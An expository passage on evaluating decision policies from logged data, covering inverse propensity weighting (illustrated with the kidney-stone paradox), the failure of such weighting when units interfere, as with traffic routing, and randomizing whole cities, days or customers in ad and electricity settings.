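Past decisions sometimes differ for reasons unrelated to the outcome, as when similar cases go to lenient and strict judges. A cautious old policy can also provide unusually complete data. Microsoft's Azure used to wait ten minutes before acting on an unresponsive virtual machine. Agarwal and colleagues could therefore work out from the records what would have happened after any shorter wait, and they estimated that adapting the wait to each case would save 19% of the lost time. Once such a policy is in use, it cuts some waits short, and the records of those cases no longer cover the full ten minutes. Further evaluation then requires randomization and logged probabilities.

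Most existing variation isn't random. Bottou and colleagues cite a comparison of two treatments for kidney stones, each given to 350 patients. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive treatment in 83%. But doctors had given the less invasive treatment mostly to patients with small stones, who do better under either treatment. Surgery was more successful for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%).

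Estimated propensities can correct for this. Of the patients with small stones, 24% had surgery, compared with 77% of those with large stones. Weighting each patient by the inverse of the estimated probability of the treatment they received gives success rates of 83% for surgery and 78% for the alternative, the reverse of the original figures. The correction assumes that no hidden factor, such as a patient's general health, affected both treatment and outcome. Random assignment makes that assumption unnecessary.

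Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues think patients who got a score but no treatment are not an adequate substitute for a holdout either. A doctor who left a patient scored as high-risk untreated may have had good reason to think the score was wrong. A model trained on such patients would underestimate the risk for the others.

### When everyone's actions affect the outcome

The proof of inverse propensity weighting assumes that the result of a case depends only on the action taken in that case. But a driver's travel time also depends on which roads other drivers take. In the example with two roads and 2,000 drivers, suppose the app sends each of its 1,000 followers to road B with probability 10% and to road A otherwise. About 1,400 drivers take A, which takes 24 minutes, and 600 take B, which takes 16. The weighted estimate for sending every follower to B is therefore 16 minutes, but 1,500 drivers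 would then be on B and the trip would take 25 minutes.

The estimate correctly describes what would happen if one more driver took road B, but it can't describe what would happen if they all did, even though the logged probabilities are correct and every action had a chance of being taken. In principle, the company could treat all 1,000 recommendations as a single action, but the probability that the app sends every follower to B by chance is 0.1^1,000, so the log will never contain an example.

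The company can instead randomize whole cities or days. On a randomly chosen half of days, every follower in a city gets the new recommendations, and on the other days everyone gets the old ones. Each day counts as one case with a propensity of 50%, so the same formula applies, but the sample is much smaller. If the average trip time varies by two minutes from day to day, a 60-day test measures the difference between the two versions with a margin of error of about plus or minus one minute, even if it covers millions of trips.

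Part of that variation is predictable. Bottou and colleagues show that the number of ad clicks on Bing varies far more over the day than between two versions of the ad system. Before comparing the versions, they subtract the number of clicks predicted from factors that the choice of version can't affect, such as the time of day. A navigation company could do the same with weekdays, school holidays and weather.

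Each period must also be long enough for the effects of the previous one to fade. A morning's traffic jam is gone by the next day, but Google's model uses average speeds from the past 17 weeks. Speeds from days with the new recommendations would therefore influence predictions on days with the old ones. To study retraining, the company would have to assign the old and new recommendations to different cities, keep the data separate and train a model for each version. Cities work better than neighbourhoods because drivers who avoid a jam in one neighbourhood may cause one in the next.

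Bottou and colleagues propose another approach for systems that have settled, such as an advertising market in which bids have adjusted to prices. They use data from the settled state to estimate how a small change would shift that state. The estimate includes advertisers' reactions, which the paper's reserve experiment left out, but the method doesn't extend to large changes, such as replacing the whole policy.

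Electricity is harder to divide than road traffic, since a connected grid has one total load. An operator could withhold its peak warning on randomly chosen hot afternoons, but in the example where demand reaches 80 GW and only 79 GW is available, it would have to disconnect customers. It could run the test on afternoons with more spare capacity, but would then have to assume that customers respond the same way when supplies are tight. A summer also has few suitable days.

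Randomizing individual customers can still show how much electricity they would have used without an intervention. If a retailer remotely adjusts 95% of its customers' thermostats to reduce electricity use and leaves a random 5% alone, the 5% give the operator a better baseline for its add-backs than the customers' use on earlier, cooler days. The comparison doesn't show what the price would have been if the retailer had left all the thermostats alone, because both groups are on the same grid.
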